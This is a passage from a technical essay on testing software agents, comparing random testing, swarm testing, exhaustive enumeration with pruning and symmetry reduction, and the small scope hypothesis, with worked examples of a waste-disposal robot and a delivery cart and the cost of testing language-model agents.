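Winikoff's setting is defensible. A robot that has just arrived in a building would know little about where the rubbish is, and a generator that imitates this will mostly produce unknown beliefs. Testers call the frequencies expected in service the operational profile. Bernot, Bouaziz and Legall (1997) note that tests drawn from this profile allow testers to evaluate reliability quantitatively, while deterministically selected tests give only as much confidence as the tester has in the selection criteria. However, tests drawn from the profile very rarely include unusual combinations. A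 uniform generator, or one that deliberately favours extreme values, finds these combinations sooner, but its failure rate alone is not enough to evaluate reliability in service.

A tester who doesn't know which of two generators is better can draw half of the tests from each. Then p is the average of their two hit probabilities, so it is at least half that of the better one, and the tester needs at most twice as many tests as with the better generator alone. For the cart, mixing the working-day generator with the one that favours extremes gives a p of about 1/16. The realistic half of the tests can still be used to estimate reliability.

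Importance sampling also uses the skewed tests to estimate the failure rate in service. The tester draws from a generator that makes failures common, then gives each failure a weight equal to its probability in service divided by its probability under the generator. For the cart's failing state, the weight is 1/100,000 divided by 1/8, or 1/12,500. If 10 out of 80 skewed runs fail, the estimated failure rate in service is 10/80 × 1/12,500, which is 1 in 100,000. Plain sampling would need about a million trips to produce ten failures. The tester must know the frequencies in service, and the estimate will omit any type of failure that the generator never produces. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026) applies importance sampling to language models, whose failures it treats as a safety concern for agents that run code and manage files. It keeps the prompt fixed and samples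 the model's continuations, so the rare event is what the model does from one starting point rather than the starting point itself.

It can be hard to write a generator that produces the distribution a tester wants. In *Tuning Random Generators*, Tjoa, Garg and colleagues (2025) give the example of a list generator that is equally likely to stop or add an element at each step. Half of its lists are empty, and half of the rest have a single element. This generator would very rarely trigger a failure that requires five particular elements, and the programmer might never notice why.

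Tjoa and colleagues built a tool that adjusts such choices automatically. The programmer can ask for a particular distribution or simply for varied and valid tests. One of their generators produces small programs in a simple typed language. Before tuning, 66% of its programs were invalid and another 25% had the same simple type. Afterwards, neither invalid programs nor any one type made up more than 0.5%. On benchmarks with planted bugs, generators tuned for variety and validity found the bugs 3.1 to 7.4 times as fast. Tuning took three to eight minutes, longer than the seconds needed to find the bugs, but a developer only does it once. The tool also lets the generator make some choices together rather than independently, which matters when a failure needs a particular combination.

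Other tools use the results of earlier tests to adjust the generator during testing. *Diversity-Guided Search-Based Testing of Large Language Model Applications* (2026) compares several of these guided searches with random testing. In one comparison on an application running GPT-4o, the search tool STELLAR found 152 failures and random testing found 103. The guided searches found significantly more failures in most of the 18 configurations. Because each test in a guided search depends on earlier ones, the formula (1 − p)ⁿ does not apply.

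### Swarm testing

Swarm testing mixes many generators instead of two, and each generator omits some features. Groce, Zhang and colleagues (2012) developed the method in *Swarm Testing* for tests with optional features, such as the operations in a sequence of commands or the language constructs in a program. A conventional random tester allows every feature in every test. A swarm tester allows each feature with probability one half, then generates random tests from the allowed features. It can draw a new set of features for every test, or prepare a few hundred sets and divide the testing time equally among them.

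Groce and colleagues illustrate the effect with a stack, a data structure that lets a program push items on and pop them off. Their stack crashes when it has to hold more than 32 items. A generator that chooses pushes and pops with equal probability triggers the crash in about 1 in 370,000 tests, because the pops keep emptying the stack. The swarm version uses only pushes in a third of its tests, only pops in another third, and both in the rest. It triggers the crash in about 1 in 16 tests.

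The overall p is the average of the hit probabilities for the different feature sets. Leaving out a feature that the failure needs lowers p to zero for that set, but leaving out one that hinders the failure may raise it from near zero to near one, so the average can be far higher than before. Groce and colleagues call it active suppression when a feature undoes progress towards the failure, as a pop does, and passive suppression when it just takes up room in a test of limited length.

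The waste-disposal robot has an active suppressor too, since endless picking can end a run before the robot gets stuck. Suppose a tester draws uniformly from the enumerated states but, in half of the tests, excludes states with beliefs that are too high. Of the remaining states, 16.5% lead to a stuck robot. Even if endless picking always comes first in the excluded states, the overall p rises from 4% to about 10%. The tests hit endless picking only half as often, but that hardly matters for such a common error.

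Random feature sets are more likely to miss failures that need many features at once. If a failure needs m features, a random set contains all of them with probability 1/2ᵐ, so the chance that none of s sets contains them all is (1 − 1/2ᵐ)ˢ. With 100 sets, there is a 96% chance that at least one contains any given five features. With 1,000 sets, the chance for ten given features is only 62%. Groce and colleagues suggest adding a set with every feature to the swarm if this is a concern.

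Their largest experiment tested 17 versions of five C compilers for a week on each of two machines. Both machines used Csmith, a generator of random C programs, one with all features and the other with 1,000 random feature sets:

| | All features | Swarm |
|---|---|---|
| Programs tested | 47,477 | 66,699 |
| Programs that crashed at least one compiler | 22,691 (48%) | 15,851 (24%) |
| Distinct crashes | 73 | 104 |

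A swarm test was half as likely as a conventional test to crash a compiler, but swarm testing found 42% more distinct crashes. The conventional tests spent much of their time repeating the same common failures. Some of the distinct crashes may come from one bug in several versions of a compiler, but swarm testing's advantage was even larger, 56 distinct crashes to 37, when Groce and colleagues counted only the buggiest version of each compiler. Swarm testing also ran more programs, because programs with fewer features are faster to generate and compile. It still performed significantly better when the conventional tester had 40% more computing time to compensate.

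Experts would have had trouble choosing the right features by hand. Pointers made 33% of the crashes that could be analysed more likely and made another 41% less likely. In one case, a compiler crashed on tightly packed data structures, but not on those that contained bitfields, because bitfields led it to skip the faulty function.

Swarm testing helped less elsewhere. In a file system with 532 planted changes, a swarm of 100 feature sets detected 97 of the changes and conventional testing detected 94. In a small library with seven operations, a swarm of ten feature sets detected 190 planted changes, conventional testing detected 187, and a swarm of twenty detected 175. With so few features and tests of only ten operations, conventional tests already omit some features by chance, and an unlucky choice of feature sets can reduce the number of changes detected.

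Later work has varied how testers choose the features. *Configuring Test Generators using Bug Reports* (2020) replaces the coin toss with information from past failures and describes the two approaches as complementary. In *FeatureFuzz* (2026), random selections from the full pool of features led to 74 distinct compiler crashes, compared with 82 from half of the pool, 84 from a quarter and 74 from an eighth. This was not quite swarm testing, because each pool stayed the same for a whole run. Three runs per pool are also too few to identify the best size.

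Leaving out features can also speed up a systematic search. *Bounded Model Checking and Feature Omission Diversity* (2016) applies this method to a tool that checks all of a program's behaviour up to a fixed limit. On a small stack program with a bug, the reduced searches produced a failing example up to 71% sooner. On a correct version, they could not prove the program correct, because none of them covered all the features together.

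## How enumeration works and how its cost grows

A completed enumeration runs the agent from every state on its list, so it cannot miss a failing state on that list by chance, as Winikoff's first 100 random tests did. The number of runs it needs grows very quickly as the agent and its environment get larger.

### Counting through the initial states

Enumeration works like the odometer of a car, except that the wheels can have different numbers of positions. Each wheel is a parameter and each position is a value. After every run, the last wheel moves on by one. Once it has gone through all its values, it returns to the first, and the wheel to its left moves on by one. Mathematicians call this counting in a mixed base, and clocks do the same with hours, minutes and seconds. The whole procedure has seven steps:

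1. List the parameters and the values that each can take within the bound.
2. Set every parameter to its first value.
3. Check that the combination makes sense. If it does not, go to step 7.
4. Reset the agent and its environment to exactly this initial state.
5. Run the agent until it stops or reaches a limit.
6. Apply the oracle, and record the state and the result.
7. Move the counter on by one and return to step 3, or stop if every wheel is back at its first value.

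The robot's capacity and load show why step 3 is necessary. Four capacities and five loads give 20 pairs, but the load exceeds the capacity in six of them, which leaves the 14 pairs that Winikoff used.

If the reset in step 4 is incomplete, the agent starts from a different state than the one on the list. For example, a robot that kept its beliefs from the previous run would invalidate the next test.

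Step 5 needs a way to stop runs that would never end. Winikoff's program aborts a run when it detects the condition that causes endless picking. More generally, the tester can stop a run of any deterministic agent once the complete state of the agent and its environment repeats, because the run will then loop forever. Where this check is impractical, the tester can limit the number of steps, but a low limit will count some slow successes as failures.

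The counter also gives every state a number. For the delivery cart, whose three parameters have ten values each, state 472 has 5 parcels, 8 doors and 3 minutes, because digits start at 0 and values start at 1. The tester can use these numbers to divide the list among several computers, resume after an interruption, or run the states in shuffled order. Shuffling affects how soon the first failure appears.

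### What a completed enumeration guarantees

If the agent is deterministic and every run passes, no initial state within the bound leads to a failure that the oracle can detect. If some runs fail, the tester has a complete list of the failing states and so knows the exact failure density, which a random sample can only estimate.

The guarantee covers only the states that the generator actually produced. Coppit and colleagues split their generator into two stages, and a programmer's mistake in the second stage left out some diagrams in which two subsystems share spare parts, which were important cases to test. A simple precaution is to calculate how many states there should be and compare this with the number generated. Coppit and colleagues caught one error in their generator this way.

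A wrong oracle or specification also undermines the guarantee. Coppit and colleagues found eight faults in the program they were testing, plus three in its specification and three in the oracle. In one case, the program's main solver and the oracle gave the same wrong answer. Both used a method valid only when failure probabilities are small, and neither checked that they were. The error was discovered only because the program's second solver, which used a different method, gave a different answer.

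If the agent is not deterministic, one run from each state does not cover everything it might do. Winikoff's basic robot chooses at random when several destinations qualify. Suppose it has a capacity of 3 and is standing empty at a clean location. It believes locations A and B each hold 1 unit of rubbish, but A actually holds 3 units and has a bin, while B is clean. If the robot goes to A first, it picks up all 3 units, drops them in the bin and gets stuck. If it goes to B first, it picks endlessly. Both runs fail, but a tester who runs the state once will record only one of the two error classes.

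Finally, the guarantee applies only within the bound. Coppit and colleagues point out that an adversary could always plant a fault just beyond it. The next section takes up the empirical question of whether real faults tend to show up within small bounds.

### The cost formula

The cost of an enumeration is the number of initial states multiplied by the cost of a run. If the parameters can take r₁, r₂, …, rₖ values and every combination is valid, then:

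total cost = r₁ × r₂ × … × rₖ × cost of one run

For the robot on a grid with L locations, the number of states is 20ᴸ × 14 × L × L. The factors are the amounts and beliefs, the pairs of capacity and load, the number of bins, and the robot's position. Winikoff's runs took about 74 microseconds each. At that speed, the larger grids would take this long:

| Grid | Initial states | Time |
|---|---|---|
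| 2 by 2 | 35,840,000 | 44 minutes (measured) |
| 3 by 2 | 3.2 × 10¹⁰ | 27 days (arithmetic) |
| 3 by 3 | 5.8 × 10¹⁴ | 1,350 years (arithmetic) |

The calculated times are probably too low, because the robot has further to travel on a larger grid. The table also counts only the number of bins, not their positions. There are 511 ways to place at least one bin on nine locations, so listing every placement would multiply the last figure by about 57.

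Adding computers is of limited help because the number needed rises quickly with grid size. A tester would need 900 computers like Winikoff's to enumerate the 3 by 2 grid in 44 minutes, and about 16 million to enumerate the 3 by 3 grid in the same time.

Coppit and colleagues had the same problem with a real program. They tested about 250,000 diagrams with up to five events in about a week, but estimated that testing the diagrams with six events would take 355 years, at two minutes each for the oracle. That works out to about 93 million diagrams, over 370 times as many as before. The time per test also rose about fiftyfold, from 2.4 seconds to two minutes. A larger bound can therefore increase both factors in the formula.

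Adding a parameter usually increases the number of initial states much more than adding a value does. Allowing the cart an eleventh parcel increases its 1,000 initial states to 1,100. Adding a battery with ten levels increases them to 10,000, more than the 8,000 produced by doubling the number of values for all three existing parameters. In general, k parameters with v values each give vᵏ states. Adding one value to one parameter multiplies the total by (v + 1)/v, while adding another parameter with v values multiplies it by v.

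A new on-off parameter only doubles the total, the same as doubling the range of an existing parameter. Raising a limit that applies to many parameters at once can increase the total much more. If the robot's locations could hold 4 units of rubbish instead of 3, and beliefs could also go up to 4, each location would have 5 × 6 = 30 combinations instead of 20. On the 2 by 2 grid, this would multiply the number of states by 1.5⁴, or about 5. Adding a fifth location would still have a far larger effect, multiplying the number by about 31. For agents with many parameters, or continuous ones, testers often use covering arrays or well-spread samples instead of full enumeration.

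### The price of a run for a language-model agent

The robot's runs cost almost nothing, so the number of states determines how much can be enumerated. For agents built on language models, such as assistants that handle email or manage files, each run is expensive. *SpecOps* (Ahmed, Feng and colleagues, 2026) presents a system that tests such agents automatically. The system uses its own language-model agents to design each test, set up the environment, give the tested agent its task and judge the result.

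Ahmed and colleagues ran 99 tests on five agents. The tests cost about $72 in total, or $0.73 each, and took 12.5 hours, or just under 8 minutes each. The average cost ranged from $0.20 for a chatbot that answers personnel questions to $1.58 for an agent that operates a desktop computer. At the overall average, Winikoff's two enumerations would cost:

| Bound | Initial states | Time for the robot | Cost at $0.73 per test | Time at SpecOps's speed, one test at a time |
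|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two locations | 33,600 | Under 3 seconds | $25,000 | 6 months |
| Four locations | 35,840,000 | 44 minutes | $26 million | 500 years |

These figures are rough. The price covers Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the language model that SpecOps itself used, but not the running costs of the tested agent. It does include designing every test and judging the result from screen captures, and in an enumeration a simple script could do some of that work. Newer models may also be cheaper. But even if the price fell tenfold, the same budget would cover only three more on-off parameters, because each one doubles the number of tests. The 99 tests that Ahmed and colleagues ran would have been enough to enumerate six on-off parameters (64 combinations) but not seven (128).

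Setting up an initial state is also harder for these agents. To test whether an assistant can reply to a colleague's request for sales projections, SpecOps has to put the request in the inbox and create the projections. Ahmed and colleagues could add messages to the test inbox only by sending new ones, so they could not choose the timestamp or the sender's domain. A tester might be able to list states that differ in these details but not create them.

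### Rejecting many invalid states at once

A tester can often shorten an enumeration without weakening its guarantee. One way is to skip invalid states in groups. The tester writes a *validity predicate*, code that examines a state and returns "valid" or "invalid". If the predicate rejects a state after reading only a few parameters, it would also reject every other state with the same values for those parameters, so the enumeration can skip them all.

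For example, if the robot has a capacity of 1 and a load of 2, its state is invalid regardless of the rubbish, beliefs, bins and position. Rejecting that pair removes 160,000 × 4 × 4 = 2,560,000 combinations, and six such rejections remove all 15,360,000 combinations with an impossible load. This pruning saves time generating states, but the robot still has to run from each of the 35,840,000 valid ones.

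Pruning is most useful when almost all combinations are invalid. *Korat* (Boyapati, Khurshid and Marinov, 2002) presents a tool that uses pruning to generate test inputs for Java programs. One example is the binary tree, in which each node can have a left child and a right child. With three nodes, there are seven links to fill in, one to the root and two from each node. Each link can be empty or lead to any of the three nodes, so there are 4⁷ = 16,384 combinations. Most of them are not trees with three nodes, because they contain loops, give a node two parents or leave some nodes out.

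Almaawi, Converse and colleagues, in *Quantifying the Exploration of the Korat Solver for Imperative Constraints*, trace the search through this example. It begins as follows:

1. All links are empty. The predicate reads the link to the root and the required size, and rejects the candidate because an empty tree does not have three nodes. It has not read the other six links, so this one check eliminates 4⁶ = 4,096 combinations.
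2. Korat goes back to the last item that the predicate read and gives it its next value. The size is fixed, so Korat changes the link to the root, which now leads to the first node. The predicate finds one node instead of three and rejects the candidate without reading the links of the other two nodes. This eliminates another 4⁴ = 256 combinations.
3. Korat makes the first node its own right child. The predicate finds a loop and rejects the candidate, which eliminates 256 more.

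The seventh candidate is a valid tree. Korat finds all five possible shapes after checking only 63 candidates.

For larger trees, the difference between the number of combinations and the number of checks is enormous. The totals in this table come from Almaawi and colleagues, and the counts for ten and twelve nodes from Boyapati and colleagues:

| Nodes | Combinations within the bound | Candidates checked | Trees generated |
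|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 16,384 | 63 | 5 |
| 10 | 7.4 × 10²¹ | 815,100 | 16,796 |
| 12 | 7.1 × 10²⁷ | 12,284,830 | 208,012 |

The search for twelve-node trees took just under four minutes on a computer of the time. Going from eleven nodes to twelve multiplies the number of combinations by more than 1,000 but the number of checks by only 3.9. The number of checks still grows exponentially, but much more slowly than the number of combinations.

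How much work Korat saves depends on the structure. In one experiment by Boyapati and colleagues, Korat generated 4.2 million linked lists from 5.0 million candidates, so it wasted little effort. In another, it checked 50 million candidates to find 122 red-black trees, which must satisfy strict balance rules. The saving also depends on the predicate. If the predicate reads the whole state before returning an answer, Korat has no unread values to skip. The predicate should therefore return "invalid" as soon as it finds a violation.

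### Merging states that differ only by symmetry

The five trees that Korat finds have different shapes. The three nodes are interchangeable, so there are 3 × 2 × 1 = 6 ways to assign them to the positions in each shape. A plain enumeration would therefore test 30 trees, six copies of each shape. With twelve nodes, each shape has about 479 million copies.

Korat avoids these copies while it builds a tree. When it fills in a link, it tries the nodes already in use and only one unused node, since the other unused nodes would lead to the same shapes. For the link to the root, it tries the first node and skips the other two, which eliminates 2 × 4,096 = 8,192 combinations, half of the total. Later, with the first node as the root and no left child, it tries the second node as the right child but not the third, which eliminates another 256.

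For trees with twelve nodes, Almaawi and colleagues attribute 91.5% of the combinations covered to symmetry and 8.5% to unread values. Both reductions are necessary, because 8.5% of the combinations is still about 6 × 10²⁶. Symmetry gave no saving for heaps, because Korat stores a heap as a list of numbers, and numbers of different sizes are not interchangeable.

Merging is safe for an agent if three conditions hold:

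- The agent and its environment behave in the same way after the swap, so that the second run is a copy of the first with the labels changed.
- The oracle gives both runs the same verdict.
- The tester keeps at least one state from each group of copies.

The robot meets these conditions if the oracle checks only whether a run fails. The basic robot can move from any location to any other in one action, so the shape of the grid makes no difference. The order of its visits can affect which error occurs first, but not whether one occurs. The tester can therefore treat all locations except the robot's starting location as interchangeable. To do this, the tester picks an order for the possible contents of a location and runs only the states in which the other locations follow that order.

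Listing every placement of the bins on the 2 by 2 grid gives 134,400,000 states. Merging reduces these to 5,997,600, which would take about 7 minutes to run. The saving is much greater on the 3 by 3 grid. Each location is one of 40 kinds, since it has one of 20 combinations of amount and belief, with or without a bin. There are about 314 million ways to choose the kinds of the eight locations other than the starting one when order does not matter. Multiplying by 40 kinds for the starting location and 14 pairs of capacity and load, then removing the states without bins, leaves about 1.75 × 10¹¹ states. At 74 microseconds per run, testing them all would take about 150 days instead of 1,350 years and would still cover every placement of the bins.

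If the oracle also checks how far the robot travels, most of this reduction disappears. Swapping two arbitrary locations can change their distances to the others, so the tester can merge only states that are rotations or reflections of each other. A square grid has eight rotations and reflections, including the one that leaves everything in place, so merging reduces the number of states by at most a factor of eight. Even these merges are unsafe if the robot breaks ties by taking the first location on a fixed list, because it may then take a longer route on the rotated grid.

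A tester also should not assume a symmetry that the program is supposed to have but might not. The cart's urgency score is the sum of three numbers, so their order should not matter, and merging states that differ only in order would reduce the 1,000 initial states to 220. The tester might then run only the states in which the numbers are in ascending order. If a bug made the cart fail with ten parcels and one door, the tester would miss the failure, because the list would contain one parcel and ten doors but not the reverse.

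## Whether a small bound catches most errors

Enumeration is practical only within small bounds, so its value depends on how many errors occur in at least one small initial state. Daniel Jackson, a computer scientist at MIT, argues that most do. He calls this the *small scope hypothesis*, and it is the basis of Alloy, his language and tool for checking software designs. In his book *Software Abstractions*, he reasons that flaws arise from "some shape being handled incorrectly", and that a small example can contain that shape just as a large one can.

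Coppit and colleagues state the hypothesis that any given fault in a program is likely to cause a failure on some small input, so testing all inputs up to a small bound should reveal a high proportion of the faults. The hypothesis allows for some faults that no small input reveals. It also depends on testing every small input rather than a handful, since the one that fails may be hard to guess.

In *Larger scope to make sure?*, an online discussion among Alloy users, one user asks about a claim that a bound of three to five objects of each kind is usually enough. According to that claim, a design that passes at this size is "highly unlikely (but not impossible)" to have a counterexample at a larger one.

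### Why a few objects are often enough

The waste-disposal robot shows why the hypothesis is plausible. Whether it gets stuck depends only on the contents of one location and its own capacity.

A grid with one location, which also contains the bin, is therefore enough. With Winikoff's ranges for rubbish, beliefs, capacity and load, it has 20 × 14 = 280 initial states. Working through the robot's plans shows that these states lead to all four classes of error that false beliefs cause. Winikoff's larger enumeration ran 128,000 times as many states and found the same four classes.

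The robot gets stuck from only nine of the 280 initial states. A tester who picked ten of the 280 at random would miss this error about 72% of the time, so even here the tester should run them all.

### Errors that need a large state or a long history

The hypothesis fails when an error depends on how large or small a quantity gets rather than on how the parts of a state are arranged. Counters that overflow, lists that fill up and tanks that run dry work normally until they reach a limit. The delivery cart fails only when its urgency score reaches 30. If the tester lets each parameter run from 1 to 9 instead of 1 to 10, all 729 initial states pass.

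The robot could have similar errors. Suppose its sensor reports amounts from 0 to 4 correctly but reports 5 units as 0. The robot would then treat a location with 5 units as clean and leave the rubbish there. No enumeration with at most 3 units per location would reveal this. Or suppose the program has room for only two bins in its list and halts when it reads a third. A bound of two bins would miss that error, however much rubbish the tester allowed.

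Other errors appear only after a long sequence of actions. On Winikoff's 2 by 2 grid, the robot can drop at most 13 loads in a run, because there are at most 12 units of rubbish on the floor and a robot with a capacity of 1 can start with one more on board. If its gripper program failed on the 14th drop, no run on this grid would reach the failure.

A tester who can change the program's limits can sometimes bring such errors within a small bound. If the cart's counter held only 0 to 5, a sum of 6 would wrap to 0, and the error would appear among the eight states in which each parameter is 1 or 2. This tests a modified cart, so the result applies to the original only if the program handles both limits the same way.

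### Measuring the hypothesis with seeded faults

To measure what share of faults a small bound catches, a researcher has to know how many faults there are. In *An Evaluation of Exhaustive Testing for Data Structures* (2003), Marinov, Andoni and colleagues therefore added faults deliberately. They made between 205 and 297 faulty versions of each of ten data structures, such as lists, trees and heaps. Each version had one small change, such as a different variable or "less than or equal to" in place of "less than".

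They then used the generator Korat to produce every valid input up to a given size and ran the original and the faulty versions on each input. A fault counted as detected if the faulty version gave a different result, damaged the data structure, ran out of memory or took far too long.

The table shows results for five of the structures. For the search tree, a bound of 3 means at most three nodes and three different values. The bounds for the other structures limit their size in similar ways.

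| Data structure | Bound 1 | Bound 3 | Bound 5 | Largest bound tested | Inputs at largest bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linked list | 58% | 99.6% | 99.6% | 99.6% (7) | 58,175 |
| Search tree | 26% | 80% | 98.5% | 99.3% (7) | 41,300 |
| Hash set | 30% | 91% | 91% | 92% (7) | 54,844 |
| Tree map | 5% | 61% | 87% | 90% (7) | 12,754 |
| Fibonacci heap | 16% | 75% | 89% | 89% (5) | 941,058 |

Across all ten structures, testing up to the largest bounds detected between 89% and 99.6% of the seeded faults. The true share is probably higher, because some of the seeded changes don't affect what the program does, so no test can detect them. Marinov and colleagues inspected a selection of the undetected changes in the Fibonacci heap and found all of them harmless. In the tree map, they could not determine whether every change they inspected was harmless, but testing up to a bound of 8 detected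 no additional faults.

One fault in the search tree shows why a particular size can matter. To remove an item, the program sometimes has to walk down a branch, and the faulty version keeps returning to the start. This makes no difference if the walk takes at most one step. Testing trees with up to four nodes runs every statement in the removal routine, but the walk never needs a second step. With five nodes it can need two, and the faulty version then loops forever.

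The results support the hypothesis, but they do not identify a size at which testing can stop. In five of the ten structures, the last increase in the bound still revealed new faults. Each step from 3 to 7 revealed one more fault in the hash set, and the step from 4 to 5 revealed 22 more in the Fibonacci heap. The choice of faults may also have favored the hypothesis, since a single small change is unlikely to create an error that appears only with hundreds of nodes.

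### Small bounds against random samples of larger inputs

Marinov and colleagues also asked whether the same number of tests would find more faults if they were chosen at random from larger inputs. For each structure, they counted the inputs at the second-largest bound and drew that many at random from the complete list at the largest bound. The random sample detected fewer faults than the complete set at the smaller bound in five structures, the same number in three and more in two. The smaller bound therefore did better in half of the ten structures, although Coppit and colleagues later described it as doing better in a majority.

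Averaged over all ten structures, the random samples did about 0.4 percentage points better. They did worse on five structures, by at most one point (one to three faults), but better by 2.0 points on a naming tree and by 5.4 points on the Fibonacci heap. Marinov and colleagues conclude only that exhaustive testing of smaller inputs *can* be more effective, which is a fair reading of the data.

The experiment also differs from random testing with an ordinary generator because its random samples contained no repeats and were drawn from larger inputs that Korat first had to enumerate. Marinov and colleagues considered it infeasible to generate valid inputs for complex structures purely at random. But for an agent such as the robot, almost any combination of values is valid, so a tester can generate large random states with very little computation.

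### Galileo and its fault trees

Seeded faults may not resemble the mistakes that programmers make. Coppit and colleagues looked for real mistakes in Galileo, a tool that NASA uses to estimate a system's reliability. Its inputs are fault trees, the failure diagrams mentioned earlier. Both the parts and the gates that combine their failures count as events, and a typical constraint is that if one part fails, another fails too.

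They aimed for a bound of six events and one constraint of each of two kinds, because two trees they already knew were tricky would fit within it. At first, their generator could not get past three events, which is enough for two parts and one gate. Its specification described everything about a tree at once, so it treated trees with the same structure but different gates or failure rates as separate problems.

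They therefore split the specification so that the generator produced outlines with placeholders, and a simple script replaced the placeholders with every allowed value. In an earlier version of the study, Coppit and colleagues reported that 16 outlines with four events stood for 1,571 complete trees. That version used one placeholder for all types of gate, which was too coarse because gates for spare parts have extra rules about what they can connect to. The corrected version groups only gate types that follow the same rules, such as "and" and "or".

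With this change, they could generate all trees without constraints up to six events. The slow oracle limited testing to five events, so they fell short of their target. Their tests still found faults in Galileo, in the specification and in the oracle, some of them in very small trees:

- Galileo mishandled a system with a main part and two spares, in which a failure of the main part also disables the second spare. The first spare should take over, but Galileo treated the whole system as failed. The tree has four events and one constraint.
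- The oracle ignored a rule that one event cannot happen before another, so it included impossible sequences of failures in its calculation.

The fault in Galileo fits the idea of a shape handled incorrectly, because the two features worked separately and the error came from their interaction. Coppit and colleagues suggest that nobody had noticed it because users had probably never built a tree that combined them, and because the resulting estimate was too pessimistic but not obviously wrong.

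This study shows that small inputs can reveal real faults in a sizeable program, but not what share of the faults they reveal, because nobody knows the total. Coppit and colleagues were not convinced that they had found all the significant faults. They knew from earlier work of subtle interactions that arise only in trees with 15 or more events, three times the size they could test exhaustively.

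### Programs that solve planning problems

Planning programs are closer to agents. Oetsch, Prischink and colleagues repeated the seeded-fault experiment in *On the Small-Scope Hypothesis for Testing Answer-Set Programs* (2012), using 20 programs made of logical rules from which a general solver works out the answers. Some of the programs plan sequences of actions. One solves Sokoban, a puzzle in which a warehouse worker pushes boxes into place, and another moves the discs in the Tower of Hanoi.

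Here the bound is the number of different names, for example of squares or discs, that can appear in an input. Small bounds again caught most of the faults, and Oetsch and colleagues report that nearly all of the undetected changes were harmless edits to redundant rules. As a rough guide, they found that a tester needs a few more names than the number already in the program plus the largest number of variables in any one rule. This agrees with Jackson's reasoning, since a faulty rule can go wrong only through the few objects it mentions.

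The evidence comes from conventional software and hand-written logical rules, not from learned policies or language-model agents. A neural network has no separate rules whose variables can be counted, so there is less reason to expect its failures to involve only a few objects. Testers of such agents would therefore need to check whether a small bound catches most errors.

### Checking a bound by enlarging it

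The practical check is to enlarge one range at a time, repeat the enumeration and see whether new error classes appear. For the robot on a single location, with capacities from 1 to 4, raising the limit on rubbish and beliefs gives these results:

| Largest amount of rubbish | Initial states | New error classes |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 84 | False finish, endless picking |
| 2 | 168 | Accidental recovery |
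| 3 | 280 | Stuck |
| 4 | 420 | None |

A tester could reasonably stop at 4 units, and for the actual robot this would be right. But if the robot had the faulty sensor described above, going to 5 units would reveal another error. This failure would also look like a false finish, so the tester would have to examine its cause to recognise it as a new error class.

Oetsch and colleagues' results show that a pause can be misleading in real programs too. For Sokoban, the share of seeded faults detected rose as follows:

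| Number of names | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faults detected | 4% | 6% | 60% | 60% | 84% | 84% | 94% |

A tester who stopped at the first increase that revealed no new faults would have stopped at five names and missed more than a third of the faults revealed with eight. Results for the hydraulic planning program also levelled off temporarily, at 55% and 70%. It is safer to continue for at least two or three steps after the last new error.

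Enlarging one range at a time can also miss errors that appear only when two ranges are enlarged together. Suppose the tester starts with at most 2 units of rubbish and a capacity of at most 2. The robot gets stuck only when both limits reach 3. If the tester raises only the rubbish limit, the robot still cannot pick up more than 2 units at once, and its belief cannot fall below −1. Raising only the capacity doesn't help either, because there are never more than 2 units to pick up.

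The tester should therefore also raise several ranges together, and can use a smaller grid to limit the running time. With a single location, raising both limits to 10 gives only 8,580 initial states, which would take less than a second at the speed of Winikoff's program. But an error that needs both five units and three bins requires at least three locations. With up to five units at each location and capacities still at most 4, there are about 9.3 million states, which would take about 12 minutes.

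Finding no new errors after several such increases is evidence that the bound is large enough, because many errors would have appeared by then. It is not proof, since an error may still lie just beyond the bound. Oetsch and colleagues show that even for a simple class of logic programs, no algorithm can decide in every case whether passing all tests within a given bound means that the program is correct.

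In special cases, a proof can cover every size. Momtahan's *Towards A Small Model Theorem for Alloy* describes a theorem that gives a size threshold for some formulas. If such a formula has no counterexample at the threshold, it has none at any size. Winikoff's corrected proof for the robot also holds at any size if its assumptions are met.

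## Which method reaches the first failure sooner

A larger bound is more likely to contain a failing initial state, but it also makes the list of states to test longer. The time to the first failure depends on how many states fail, where they are in the list and how long each test takes.

### The same states in shuffled order

For a fair comparison, both methods should choose from the same N initial states, f of which lead to failure. Suppose random testing draws uniformly from these states and enumeration runs through them in shuffled order. Then the only difference is that random testing can repeat a state.

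Each random test fails with probability f/N, so the first failure takes N/f tests on average. In the shuffled list, the f failing states divide the N − f passing states into f + 1 groups, including those before the first failure and after the last. Every order is equally likely, so the groups have the same average size, and an average of (N − f)/(f + 1) passing states come before the first failure. Adding the failing test gives an average of (N + 1)/(f + 1) tests.

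| Agent | States N | Failing states f | Average tests, shuffled enumeration | Average tests, uniform random testing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cart, counter up to 29 | 1,000 | 1 | 500.5 | 1,000 |
| Cart, counter up to 27 | 1,000 | 6 | 143 | 167 |
| Robot with a battery for 25 steps | 57,344 | 4 | 11,469 | 14,336 |
| Robot that gets stuck | 35,840,000 | 1,419,120 | 25.3 | 25.3 |

Random testing takes about 1 + 1/f times as many tests as shuffled enumeration to reach the first failure, where f is the number of failing states. That is about twice as many tests with one failing state, 10% more with ten, and 1% more with a hundred.

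The advantage of enumeration also appears late in testing. If only one state fails, the chance of having found it equals the share of states tried so far. After 500 tests of the cart, shuffled enumeration has tried half of the states, so it has a 50% chance. Random testing has repeated some states and tried only about 394 different ones, so it has a 39% chance. After 100 tests, the chances are 10% and 9.5%, because there have been few repeats. Repeats hardly matter in a long list. If a tester draws 1,000 states at random from the robot's 35,840,000, the chance that any state comes up twice is only about 1.4%.

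### Why a fixed order can be much slower

Most enumerations test the states in a fixed order, not a shuffled one. For the cart whose counter runs up to 27, an ascending list reaches the first of the six failing states (eight parcels, ten doors and ten minutes) at the 800th test, while a descending list reaches one at the third. Random testing takes 167 tests on average, whatever the order of the list.

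Failing states tend to cluster because they share the values that cause the failure. If the cart failed whenever it carried ten parcels, and the number of parcels was the first parameter, all 100 failing states would be at the end of the ascending list. Enumeration would reach the first one on test 901. If the cart instead failed whenever the oldest parcel had waited ten minutes, and this was the last parameter, every tenth state would fail, and enumeration would reach the first failure on test 10. The failure density is 10% in both cases, so random testing takes ten tests on average.

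The gap can be even larger for the robot, which gets stuck only if its capacity is at least 3. If the tester's list starts with a capacity of 1 and changes the capacity least often, the robot cannot get stuck from any of the first 12.8 million states. Running these would take about 16 minutes at the speed of Winikoff's program. Uniform random draws from the same list would produce a stuck robot after about 25 tests.

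### When random testing overtakes an ordered list

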